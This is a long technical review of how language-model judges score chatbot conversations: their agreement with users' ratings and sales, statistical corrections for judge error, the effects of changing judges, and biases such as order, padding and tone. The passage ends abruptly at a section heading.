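All seven judges were better at noticing when a claim had become broader than when it had become more confident, though one only barely. Average sensitivity was 0.383 for breadth and 0.262 for confidence. Deleting a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict only 21 percent of the time. If judges of medical conversations have the same weakness, they could give "this may be an infection" and "this is an infection" the same score, even though a patient might act very differently on the two.

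Most of the seven judges were small or inexpensive models, and none of them rated conversations in this test, so 0.319 is a poor guide to how a stronger judge would do on chatbot transcripts. The method could be used on transcripts if people can agree on which edits change quality. Even for scientific sentences, the annotators disagreed so much about two of the five kinds of wording-only edit that the researchers dropped both. Those two kinds made sentences longer, so the test provides little evidence of how judges react to length. Agreement would presumably be harder to reach for a construct such as tact, which depends largely on wording.

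### Predicting users' own ratings

The obvious criterion for a satisfaction score is the user's own rating. Wang and colleagues compared judges' scores with users' ratings, and the judges did poorly. A simple baseline in the same study, which copies the rating that the same user gave a similar reply during a different kind of task, helps to explain why.

| Method | Correlation with the user's rating | F1 for finding dissatisfied users (0 to 1) |
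|---|---|---|
| Five judges with no information about the user | 0.13 to 0.21 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| The user's rating of a similar past reply | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| A judge with a memory of the user | 0.36 | 0.37 |

The baseline does not assess the new reply, yet its predictions correlate more highly with users' ratings than the scores of any judge given the conversation but no information about the user. This is probably partly because some people rate more generously than others. If Ana gives almost everything a 5 and Ben gives almost everything a 3, predicting 5 for Ana and 3 for Ben will correlate highly with their ratings without showing which replies either of them preferred. Subtracting each user's average from both the ratings and the predictions would remove this advantage.

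The memory in the third row records a user's average rating and what seemed to separate the replies they found satisfying from those they didn't. For example, one user might need exact prices before giving a 4, while another is content with a list of ideas. The judge with this memory was clearly better than the baseline at finding replies that left users dissatisfied, so it was doing more than tracking how generously each user rates.

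Even so, a correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13 percent of the variation in ratings, and 0.21 for about 4 percent. Ratings seem to depend heavily on the user's standards and circumstances, which a transcript may barely mention. Without information about the user, a judge can at best estimate how satisfied a typical person would be. This may be enough to compare average replies, but it is a weak basis for telling a manager that a particular customer left unhappy.

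A transcript might reveal more than these figures suggest. All the judges in the table used Qwen3-8B, a small model. When Wang and colleagues gave the memory to GPT-5.4-mini instead, the correlation reached 0.42 on a subset of 20 users, but they didn't try a stronger model without the memory. The judges also saw each conversation only up to the reply they were rating, so they couldn't use the user's reaction to it. Most ratings were 4 or 5, which tends to lower correlations. Because users rated each reply only once, nobody knows how consistent their ratings were or how high a correlation a perfect judge could reach. The participants were Chinese speakers, many of them students, who were planning meals, gifts, trips or courses of study, and other users' ratings may be easier or harder to predict.

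Balepur and colleagues tested whether four language models could predict if a user would be satisfied with an output. They matched each output that a user disliked with two that the same user liked, one of them chosen for its similar style, so knowing how generous a user is would not have helped. The models received the information the user had seen, a definition of the possible fault and six worked examples. None did significantly better than always answering "satisfied", which would be right two thirds of the time. Changing the number of examples or removing the definitions made little difference.

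This result is discouraging, but the models may still have had useful information. Suppose a judge sees 100 outputs that users disliked and 200 that they liked, and it flags 50 from each group as disliked. It is right on 200 of 300, the same as always answering "satisfied". Yet half of the outputs it flags are ones users disliked, compared with a third of all outputs, so its flags could help reviewers decide what to review first. Balepur and colleagues used off-the-shelf models and suggest that reward models trained on more user data might do better. Their result is a good reason not to use such a judge as a substitute for asking users, but it might still help to choose which users to ask.

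### Quality scores and sales

Companies often care about what users do after a conversation as well as how they rate it. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese matchmaking service where parents talk to an agent about finding a partner for an adult child, and the agent tries to sell them a subscription. Claude Opus 4.6 rated the agents from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, including how well they discovered the customer's needs, judged when to press ahead or hold back, and remembered earlier messages.

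The researchers began with a pilot of 14 conversations, which couldn't show whether higher scores went with more sales among agents of the same kind. Human agents had made all three sales, and an AI agent had handled ten of the eleven conversations without a sale, so comparing sales with failures was almost the same as comparing people with the AI. The researchers had also chosen the human conversations in a way that favoured successful ones, and the AI conversations for high engagement. Conversations without a sale had a higher average score than those with one, 2.70 against 2.48. The AI scored much better than the human agents on memory, for example, which raised its total.

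A larger study of 60 conversations, all with human agents, removed that confusion. The 25 conversations that led to a payment now scored higher than the other 35, by 2.82 to 2.46. The overall score had a rank correlation of 0.27 with sales. For individual criteria, the correlation was 0.37 for discovering needs, 0.35 for pacing and 0.02 for memory. Only discovering needs and pacing were statistically significant after a correction for testing seven criteria. The link between pacing and sales remained when the researchers adjusted for conversation length.

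An average that includes criteria unrelated to sales tends to predict sales less well than its most predictive criteria. When the researchers gave pacing 40 percent of the weight and memory none, the correlation with sales rose from 0.27 to 0.35. They derived these weights from the pilot, so the new conversations were a partly independent test. With only 60 conversations, the true gain could easily be smaller or larger.

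The researchers attribute the near-zero correlation for memory to the rubric rather than the judge, because remembering details may not help sell subscriptions. That is plausible, but they had no human ratings of the same conversations, and a judge that measured memory badly could have produced the same result.

Pacing may be linked to sales because good timing persuades customers to buy, or because customers who already want to buy make an agent's timing look good. Testing this would require randomly assigning customers to agents who pace conversations differently and then comparing sales. The larger study also included only human agents, so it doesn't show that the scores predict sales for AI agents, which the rubric was meant to rate.

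Sales are also a questionable measure of the quality of these conversations. The researchers found trust problems after the purchase in half of a set of conversations that ended in a sale, and many customers mentioned refunds. Some buyers were elderly parents who had bought on impulse late at night. A score that predicted sales perfectly would count all of these conversations as successes. The researchers cap an agent's pacing score if the agent keeps selling after three refusals, a rule based on ethics rather than sales data. A better criterion might be whether customers were still glad of the purchase three months later.

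### Ranking systems with an imperfect judge

Automated scores might still be useful for comparing systems even if all these criticisms are correct, because a judge that is often wrong about individual users could still rank systems correctly on average.

Suppose users' satisfaction is 0.2 standard deviations higher with system A than with system B, and a judge's scores correlate with users' ratings at only 0.3. The expected gap between the systems' scores is then 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06 standard deviations. If the judge scores one conversation from each system, A will score higher about 52 percent of the time. With 100 conversations from each, A's average score will be higher 66 percent of the time, and with 5,000 from each, more than 99 percent.

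This calculation assumes that the judge isn't biased towards either system. If the judge adds 0.1 standard deviations to B's scores because of B's style, the expected gap becomes −0.04, and a comparison of 5,000 conversations from each system will favor B about 98 percent of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the correlation of 0.3 comes from differences in the quality of the replies. If it comes entirely from the judge's scores tracking how generously each user rates, A and B will get the same average whenever the same people use both, no matter how many conversations are scored. A correlation on single conversations therefore can't establish whether a judge ranks systems well, which has to be tested directly.

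*NARRA-GYM for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) offers some direct evidence from interactive fiction. Nine language models each ran stories for eight simulated players, and three judges scored all 72 sessions. Twelve people also played stories based on their own experiences and each rated three to eight models, without knowing which model was which. Both the judges and the people ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 as the top two. Two unrelated rankings of nine models would share the same top two once in 36 times.

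The players' and judges' rankings diverged below the top two. For example, players rated the stories of Qwen3.5 and Doubao more favourably than the judges did. Huang and colleagues think players valued qualities that a rubric doesn't easily capture, such as a natural pace, prose that made them want to continue, and emotional moments that felt earned. They may be right, but the divergence could have other causes. There were only 12 players, and they rated different sessions from the ones the judges scored. The judges' story quality scores for the models in third, fourth and fifth place also differed by just 0.06 points, so the order of those models could have changed by chance.

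In the same study, judges disagreed widely about single sessions, although their average still identified the best models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6's eight sessions, the highest and lowest judges' scores for user experience were 3 points apart on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. One judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 5.00 across them, so its scores can't have distinguished the better sessions from the worse ones. Highly ranked models could also give some players a bad session. Claude Opus 4.6 came second overall, but its story-quality scores ranged from 1.38 to 4.52 depending on the simulated player.

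Wang and colleagues rely more heavily on the ranking defence. They gave their judge a memory of each user and used it to compare seven models at 300 points in past conversations, where each model wrote the next reply. Kimi K2.6 came first with an average predicted satisfaction of 4.81, and MiniMax M2.7 came last with 4.43. The published confidence intervals account for differences between users but not for any consistent bias in the judge toward one model's style. No users rated the new replies, so the ranking remains a prediction.

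To support the defence properly, researchers would need to randomly assign real users to a range of systems, collect the users' ratings or later outcomes, and compare each system's average user result with the judge's average score for the same conversations. Some systems should be close in quality and some should differ in style, because a judge that can only separate excellent systems from terrible ones adds little. Some should also have been released after the developers finished tuning the judge.

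The precision of the correlation depends more on the number of systems than on the number of conversations. With ten systems, a correlation of 0.6 between users' averages and the judge's would have a 95 percent interval from about 0 to 0.9, even if each average came from a million conversations. A correlation of 0.95, like the one Meta found for Love reactions across ten versions of its chatbot, would have an interval from about 0.8 to 0.99. Models from different companies are likely to differ more in style than versions of one chatbot do, so a judge would have to pass the same test on those models before anyone used it to rank them.

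## Scoring large conversation datasets and correcting for judge error

A judge that is equally harsh on all systems can still rank them correctly, but its harshness will inflate a published failure rate, such as a company's announcement that 10 percent of its conversations went badly.

### From logs to a percentage

Researchers who study large conversation datasets usually draw a sample, discard the conversations they can't or aren't allowed to score, run a classifier on the rest and publish totals. The sampling and discarding determine whose conversations the totals describe.

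Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025 and picked one message from each. They left out users who had opted out of sharing messages for training, gave their age as under 18, weren't logged in, or had banned or deactivated accounts. They also left out conversations that users had deleted, which could affect a quality score because people may be more likely to delete conversations that didn't help them.

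A program called Privacy Filter then removed personal details, and a language model classified the messages. A message such as "10 more" makes no sense alone, so the model also received up to ten earlier messages, each truncated to 5,000 characters. The quality classifier also received the next two messages. The researchers never saw a transcript, only the labels, which they averaged over 28 days. When they linked usage to people's occupations, they could see results only for groups of at least 100 users.

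A company that scores its own chatbot usually wants to trace individual records too. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (Kumar M, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline at the American retailer Lowe's that scores about 50,000 chatbot records a day and has scored more than 2 million. The pipeline drops records with an empty message or no user identifier and splits the rest into four parts that run in parallel. A judge rates each reply from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and truthfulness. If the judge's output is missing or malformed, the pipeline runs that record again, up to three times. This is better than discarding the record, because a judge may fail most often on long, complicated conversations, and dropping these would make the chatbot look better than it is.

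The pipeline also stores the judge's name, the prompt version and the settings with every score. Without that record, nobody could later tell whether a score changed because of the chatbot or the judge.

### Validation on other people's conversations

Researchers who are not allowed to read transcripts cannot check how well a classifier labels them. Chatterji and colleagues therefore compared their classifiers with human labels on conversations from the public WildChat collection. They also released labels for 100,000 WildChat messages for others to inspect.

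WildChat users accessed OpenAI's models through a third-party website and knew that strangers might read their messages, so they presumably asked for less advice about their marriages than ordinary ChatGPT users do. A classifier that correctly labels complaints about faulty code might still mislabel messages from people who are upset about something else, and a test on WildChat would include few messages that could reveal this error.

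To validate one analysis of Claude conversations, Anthropic had human raters label conversations that users had opted in to share, and compared their labels with Claude's. These conversations came from the product under study, but users who opt in may differ from those who don't. The raters had trouble agreeing on exact topics because a conversation about a difficult situation at work, for example, could include advice on a colleague, career coaching and a discussion of burnout.

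### OpenAI's Interaction Quality classifier

Chatterji and colleagues' Interaction Quality classifier labels exchanges Good, Bad or Unknown. The ratio of Good to Bad exchanges rose from about 3 to more than 4, and it also varied by topic. Over the whole period, it was above 7 for self-expression, which includes chitchat and talk about relationships, 2.7 for technical help, and 1.7 for multimedia, which is mostly making and analysing images.

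There is little evidence that these labels match human judgement. A commentary on the blog Thoughtful Technologist reports that Chatterji and colleagues validated their classifiers on 149 WildChat conversations, and that human raters agreed with one another less on interaction quality (a kappa of 0.13) than on conversation topic (0.46). The low kappa may partly reflect a large share of Unknown labels. But if people can't agree on which exchanges were Bad, nobody can say how many the classifier missed. The sample is also too small to estimate the classifier's detection rate precisely. If a tenth of the 149 conversations were Bad, and the classifier found 10 of those 15, the 95 percent interval for its detection rate would run from about 42 to 85 percent.

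Chatterji and colleagues divide messages into Asking (seeking information or advice), Doing (requesting a piece of work) and Expressing. Asking messages scored highest both on the classifier and in users' direct feedback. This agreement suggests the classifier detects real differences in how well each kind of request goes, but it doesn't establish the true level of the ratio.

OpenAI published the prompts for the study's other classifiers but not for this one, so outsiders can't check how it classifies a message like "thanks, but that's the wrong year" or run the same test on another company's chatbot.

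The rise in the ratio from three to four is more reliable than either number, because the researchers scored the whole period with one model, GPT-5, so a change of judge can't have caused it. But the way people used ChatGPT did change. Technical help fell from 12 to around 5 percent of messages over the year to July 2025, which should raise the ratio, while multimedia grew from 2 to just over 7 percent, which should lower it. Those two shifts roughly cancel. Asking also grew, from about 46 percent of messages to just under 52, which could account for part of the rise. The published ratios for each topic are averages over the whole period, so they can't show how much the ratio rose within topics.

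The classifier's mistakes could also have become rarer as the conversations changed. Suppose 6 percent of exchanges were truly Bad throughout, the classifier caught 70 percent of them, and it labelled a steady 30 percent of all exchanges Good. If it wrongly marked 6.2 percent of the other exchanges Bad in late 2024 and 3.5 percent in mid-2025, the ratio of Good to Bad would rise from 3 to 4 with no change in users' experience. A decline in technical help could reduce these errors, since a classifier can mistake pasted error messages for anger, as happened in the Google study. But it probably didn't cause the whole reduction, because the classifier would have had to misread more than a third of the technical messages that disappeared from the mix.

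Changes in how ChatGPT writes are harder to rule out. If newer versions end more replies by offering, for example, to turn a recipe into a shopping list, more users will answer "yes please", and a classifier might count that as satisfaction. The trend is reasonable evidence that adults with consumer accounts expressed more satisfaction relative to dissatisfaction than before. But many users express neither, so it isn't evidence that four users were satisfied for each one who wasn't.

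### Anthropic's AI Fluency Index

The same kind of pipeline can score users. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) measures how often people show skill in working with Claude. It starts from a list of 24 behaviours that professors Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller developed with the company. Only 11, such as clarifying a goal, giving examples or questioning the AI's reasoning, are visible in a chat. The other 13 include being honest about AI's role in finished work, and Anthropic says some of these matter most.

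The researchers analysed 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026, after a screener had removed greetings, test messages, single-word exchanges and pure chitchat. Claude Sonnet 4 then answered one yes-or-no question per behaviour. In 85.7 percent of conversations, users refined their work over several exchanges instead of accepting the first reply. Those conversations averaged 2.67 other behaviours, compared with 1.33 in the rest. In the 12.3 percent of conversations that produced an artifact, such as a document or an app, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. They were less likely to notice missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7) or question Claude's reasoning (3.1).

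Anthropic reports three checks on these figures, but none of them tests whether the classifiers were right.

| Check | Result | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Rates on each day of the week | Most behaviours varied by 1 to 5 points | An unusual day that distorts the sample |
| Rates in six languages | Most varied by 3 points or fewer | A pattern that exists in only one language |
| Reading 200 chats that the screener removed | None showed any of the behaviours | A screener that discards skilled users |
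| Human labels for the chats that were scored | None reported | Behaviours that the classifiers miss or imagine |

A classifier that answered "yes" at random 30 percent of the time would pass the first two checks, because its rates would be close to 30 percent on every day and in every language. The review of excluded chats tests only the screener. It found no fluent behaviour in 200 chats, so the true share of excluded chats with any is probably below 1.5 percent, and the screener is unlikely to have changed which behaviours rank highest. Excluding these chats did raise all the rates, because they would have counted as conversations with no fluent behaviour.

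Classifier errors could affect the main findings too. Conversations in which users refine their work are presumably longer, which gives a classifier more chances to falsely detect a behaviour. If each user message independently had a 1 percent chance of triggering a false "yes", the classifier would wrongly flag 3 percent of conversations with three messages and 14 percent of those with fifteen. The 5.6-fold difference that Anthropic found in how often users question Claude's reasoning may therefore be partly due to length. Longer conversations also give users more real opportunities to do so.

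Anthropic's classifiers found that users questioned Claude's reasoning less often in conversations with artifacts. Anthropic suggests that polished work may discourage scrutiny, that facts may matter less in such tasks, or that users may test the result elsewhere. The classifiers might also be worse at recognising scrutiny when it concerns an app. Suppose users question Claude's reasoning in 20 percent of conversations of both kinds, but the classifier detects 80 percent of these in ordinary conversations and 65 percent in those with artifacts. It would report 16 and 13 percent, a gap about as large as the one Anthropic found. Checking the classifier against a few hundred human labels from each kind of conversation would show whether this happened.

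### How judge error changes a rate

For yes-or-no labels, sensitivity and specificity describe a judge's errors. If the label is "bad", sensitivity is the share of truly bad conversations that the judge labels bad, and specificity is the share of all other conversations that it does not label bad.

Suppose 770 of 10,000 conversations are bad, a true rate of 7.7 percent, and the judge has a sensitivity of 70 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. It correctly flags 539 of the bad conversations and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 9,230, or about 461. The company therefore reports about 1,000 bad conversations, or 10 percent, although nearly half of them were fine.

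If specificity then falls to 93 percent, perhaps because users have started pasting in more error messages, false alarms rise to 646 and the reported rate to 11.9 percent. The true rate of bad conversations hasn't changed, but anyone reading the dashboard would conclude that the chatbot had got worse by almost a fifth.

When bad conversations are rare, small changes in specificity affect the reported rate much more than small changes in sensitivity, because there are far more good conversations to misjudge. A two-point fall in sensitivity would have changed the reported rate by only 0.15 points.

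The same judge can also underestimate how many conversations are bad. If 30 percent were bad, it would report 24.5 percent, because the bad conversations it missed would outnumber the good ones it wrongly flagged. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the share of bad conversations at which the two kinds of error cancel, which is 14.3 percent for this judge. The judge overestimates the share below that point and underestimates it above, so a chatbot's real improvements and failures both look smaller than they are.

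### Correcting with the judge's error rates

If a company knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards to the true rate. Let θ be the true share of bad conversations, p the share that the judge reports, S its sensitivity and C its specificity. The reported share consists of the bad conversations that the judge catches and the good ones that it wrongly flags:

p = Sθ + (1 − C)(1 − θ)

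Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

p = (S + C − 1)θ + (1 − C)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + C − 1) / (S + C − 1)

For the judge above, this is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.65, or 7.7 percent. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for language-model judges.

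The judge's errors multiply real differences by the denominator, here 0.65, so if the true bad rate falls by 5 points, the reported rate falls by only 3.25. If Anthropic's classifier had these error rates in both kinds of conversation, the reported 5.2-point gap in noticing missing context would mean a true gap of 8 points. Judge error can create a difference where none exists only if the error rates differ between the two groups.

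*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a small denominator makes the correction unstable. A judge with 60 percent sensitivity and 60 percent specificity gives a denominator of 0.2, so a one-point error in the reported rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected rate. The company also has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human-labelled conversations, and those estimates have their own errors.

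*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, applies the formula. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, it correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs (87.1 percent sensitivity) and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (96.8 percent specificity). The researchers used these figures to correct the rates across 65,704 pairs.

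That is a good judge, but three false alarms in 94 are too few to estimate its specificity precisely. The 95 percent interval runs from about 91 to 99 percent. If the judge had called 10 percent of a set of pairs similar, the corrected rate would be 8.1 percent, but it could be from about 1 to 10 percent depending on the true specificity within that interval. The researchers allowed for this by redrawing the sensitivity and specificity at random 10,000 times and correcting the rate each time. In each round they also redrew the 82 papers, because pairs from the same paper are related. A company could redraw its users in the same way.

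Lee and colleagues give a formula for the interval instead. If the judge has scored n conversations, and people have labelled m₁ bad and m₀ other conversations to measure its errors, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · C(1 − C)/m₀ + θ² · S(1 − S)/m₁] / (S + C − 1)²

The first term is tiny when n is a million. The other two depend only on the human labels, so after a point the only way to improve the estimate is to have people label more conversations. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first, perhaps ten of each kind, to work out whether more good examples or more bad ones would narrow the interval most.

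### Correcting with a labelled random sample

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need the judge's error rates. The judge labels everything, people label a random sample of the same conversations, and the average gap between them corrects the judge's rate:

corrected rate = judge's rate on everything + average of (human label − judge's label) on the sample

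Each label is 1 for bad and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judge labels a million conversations and calls 10 percent bad. In a random sample of 1,000, people call 80 bad and the judge calls 104 bad. The human label minus the judge's label averages −0.024, so the corrected rate is 10 − 2.4, or 7.6 percent.

The human labels alone would give an estimate of 8 percent. The judge flagged 10.4 percent of the sample but only 10 percent of the whole dataset, so the sample probably has a slightly higher share of bad conversations than the dataset does. Using the judge's labels to correct for this difference improves the estimate.

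A refinement called PPI++ controls how far the judge's labels can move the estimate:

corrected rate = human rate on the sample + λ · (judge's rate on everything − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones. For the judge in the example, it is about 0.51.

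The next table compares the methods on a million conversations with a true bad rate of 7.7 percent, using the same judge and 1,000 human labels on a random sample. It assumes the sample matches the full dataset exactly.

| Method | Estimate (percent) | 95 percent margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's labels, uncorrected | 10.0 | ±0.06 |
| The 1,000 human labels alone | 7.7 | ±1.65 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 7.7 | ±2.34 |
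| Prediction-powered inference | 7.7 | ±1.62 |
| PPI++ | 7.7 | ±1.35 |

The uncorrected rate looks by far the most precise, but its margin of error excludes the true value. The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse than ignoring the judge, and ordinary prediction-powered inference does only slightly better than ignoring it. Even with a million automated labels, PPI++ is only as precise as 1,500 human labels would be without a judge, which saves the company the cost of 500 human labels.

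This judge contributes little because its labels correlate with the human ones at only 0.58. With a correlation of 0.9, the same 1,000 human labels would be worth about 5,300. A weak judge may still be worth running to find conversations for engineers to read, but a company that only wants the overall rate should consider spending its money on more human labels instead.

### Which correction to use

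Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled conversations to be a random sample of those the judge scored. The Rogan–Gladen correction requires only that the judge make errors at the same rates in both sets. A company that has to validate its judge on public chats for privacy reasons can't meet the first requirement but may meet the second.

Suppose 20 percent of the conversations in a public collection are bad, and the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on them as on the company's own traffic. The judge will flag 18 percent of the public conversations, which is 2 percentage points too low. Prediction-powered inference would add those 2 points to the company's 10 percent, giving 12 percent, which is further from the true 7.7 percent than the uncorrected figure. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 7.7 percent, because it adjusts using only the judge's error rates, which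 are the same in both sets.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found a similar trade-off. Its method learns the expected human rating for each judge score, and its intervals were about one-ninth as wide as those of the Rogan–Gladen correction. But when the share of positive cases differed between the labelled data and the test data, its estimates were off by as much as 14 points in either direction, while the average error of the Rogan–Gladen estimates stayed below 1 point.

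That advantage disappears if the judge's error rates change. In the earlier example, the reported rate was 11.9 percent after the judge's specificity fell to 93 percent. Correcting that figure with the old specificity of 95 percent gives 10.5 percent. The correction would increase the false rise from 1.9 to 2.8 percentage points.

Comparing several chatbots raises the same problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that the Rogan–Gladen correction can use one set of labels for every chatbot if the judge errs at the same rates on all of them, whereas PPI++ needs labels for each. A judge that favours one chatbot's style does not meet this condition. Error rates can also differ between groups of users, and a correction that is right overall will then be wrong for each group.

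Outsiders can't apply either correction to ChatGPT's Interaction Quality scores. Prediction-powered inference needs human labels on the scored conversations, and the researchers had none. The other correction needs the judge's error rates from WildChat, which can't be estimated because the raters there barely agreed.

Both methods also treat the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that raters either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. If neither is true, the corrected figure estimates how often these particular raters would have called a conversation bad.

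In the Lowe's pipeline, four trained annotators labelled 12,980 records, but only one person labelled each record, so Kumar M and colleagues couldn't measure how often the annotators agreed. If each annotator received a random share, comparing their averages would show whether one labelled more generously than the others, but not how often two people would label the same record differently. Having a second person label 500 of the records would have added about 4 percent to the work.

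The headline result, an F1 of 0.93, measures how well the judge identified what a customer wanted and which products the message was about, not how well it scored quality. Kumar M and colleagues report no agreement figures for helpfulness, truthfulness or clarity, although they plan to add correlations in later work. A manager who saw "0.93" beside a helpfulness score could easily assume that the helpfulness score had been validated too.

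Any correction would also need to account for how the records were sampled. The sample balances common and rare kinds of request, which is sensible for testing a classifier. But if delivery complaints make up 5 percent of traffic and 25 percent of the labelled records, each of those labels should get a weight of one-fifth in an estimate of the overall rate.

### When the judge changes

Companies regularly replace their judges because models improve or suppliers withdraw them. If scores change after a replacement, the new judge may be more accurate, biased in a different direction, or better on some kinds of conversation and worse on others. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) calls this problem "evaluator-replacement ambiguity".

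Two judges can be equally accurate and still report different rates of bad conversations. If 7.7 percent of conversations are truly bad, a judge with 70 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity labels 93.1 percent of conversations correctly, as does a judge with 94 percent sensitivity and 93 percent specificity. But the first judge reports that 10 percent of conversations are bad, and the second reports 13.7 percent. A team that tested the second judge, found the same accuracy and switched to it would see the reported rate rise by more than a third, even if the true rate stayed the same.

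Yang and colleagues tested whether larger or newer models make better judges. They used four sizes of Qwen3, an open model, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. On four sets of human judgements, they compared each judge with the next one up. After a correction for making 18 comparisons, only two showed a reliable gain in accuracy, both from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size. No judge was the most accurate on all four datasets, and on one of them the largest Qwen3 was slightly less accurate than the smallest, at 76.9 percent against 77.9 percent.

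These results cover fairly small upgrades within two model families, and a much stronger judge could bring a real improvement. They also measure accuracy rather than reported rates, so they don't show how much the figures on a company's dashboard would change. But they are a good reason not to assume that a newer judge's figures are more accurate.

Majority voting, a common way to make a judge more reliable, helped very little in this audit. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, the smallest Qwen3 was right 46.3 percent of the time when it judged each item once and 48.2 percent with five votes. The votes came from the same model, which mostly repeated its own mistakes. Combining different models under the same prompt also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

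The software around a judge can also change results. In one of the audit's experiments, two judges debated their verdicts, and accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points. But when the program couldn't read a judge's first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A, and it didn't log how often this happened. Yang and colleagues therefore don't attribute the gain to the debate. A company could cause a similar shift by changing only the code that reads its judge's answers.

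Rescoring old conversations with the new judge is the cleanest way to keep scores comparable after changing judges. Chatterji and colleagues in effect did this by applying GPT-5 to more than a year of messages. A company that has deleted its old transcripts can't do this, so it should run both judges on the same conversations before it switches. If the old judge rates 10 percent of January's conversations as bad and the new one rates 13.7 percent as bad, the company should compare the new judge's February figure with 13.7 percent. Human labels on a random part of the January sample would also show which judge was more accurate.

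The comparison has to be repeated when the conversations change, because two judges that differ by 3.7 points on questions about deliveries may differ by more on requests for refunds. Kumar M and colleagues suggest saving money by using a small model to score everyday traffic and a larger one to score risky or doubtful cases. The same caution applies here, because if the company averages the two models' scores together, its overall figure will move whenever the share of cases sent to the larger model changes.

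## Superficial features that raise scores, and deliberate manipulation

A feature of a reply is superficial if changing it changes the score but not the construct the score is supposed to measure. The same feature can therefore be superficial for one construct and relevant to another. A warm apology to the man with the cracked kettle lid is superficial if the score is supposed to measure correctness, but relevant if it is supposed to measure how he felt. Extra length is superficial if it is padding rather than useful information, such as the delivery date he needed.

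To isolate a feature, researchers change it and hold everything else as constant as they can, as in the invariance tests described earlier. The best recent comparison comes from Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. They took pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, changed one thing, and counted how many verdicts flipped. Because judges sometimes change their minds when they simply see the same prompt again, the researchers subtracted those flips:

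excess = share of verdicts that flip after the change − share that flip on a plain repeat

If 26 of 100 verdicts flip after the change and 10 flip on a repeat, the excess is 16 per hundred. The table gives the excess for two older judges and the range for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five 2026 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers swap places | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
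| Padding added to the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Padding added to the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Either answer rewritten in an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |
| Invented citation added to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |

### Order of presentation

The table suggests that order bias, the best-known bias of early judges, has almost disappeared, but other recent tests still find it in some judges. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared pairs of summaries in both orders and had to pick a winner each time. Swapping the order flipped between 24 and 53 percent of verdicts, depending on the judge. *BayesJudge* (2026) found almost no order preference in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a strong one in Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the 908 comparisons in which order seemed to sway Haiku, it favoured the second summary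 in 794 and the first in one.

These studies differ in both their judges and the difficulty of their comparisons. Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. In most of their tests, 30 percent of verdicts flipped when the model had given its choice a probability below 0.6, compared with 3 percent when the probability was above 0.9. When two summaries of the same article are both competent, a judge may have little besides their order on which to base a choice, especially if it can't declare a tie. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no order bias in five judges, but the two answers were identical and the judges could declare a tie.

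One proposed explanation is that language models give more weight to text near the beginning of their input. That could make them prefer the first answer, but it doesn't explain why Haiku 4.5 preferred the second.

The standard correction for order bias is to ask the judge twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This cancels the bias but can discard a lot of information. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four older families of open models gave conflicting verdicts on 55.4 percent of pairs. Choosing at random would produce conflicts on only 50 percent, so these judges were often following the order. The correction turned all of those pairs into ties, including any in which the judge had a real preference that was weaker than its order bias.

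Averaging probabilities keeps more of that information. If a judge gives answer A a 90 percent chance of being better when A comes first and 40 percent when it comes second, the average is 65 percent, and A wins. For the typed decision models, averaging changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points. Both corrections require running the judge twice on each pair, and neither applies to a judge that scores one conversation at a time.

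### Length and formatting

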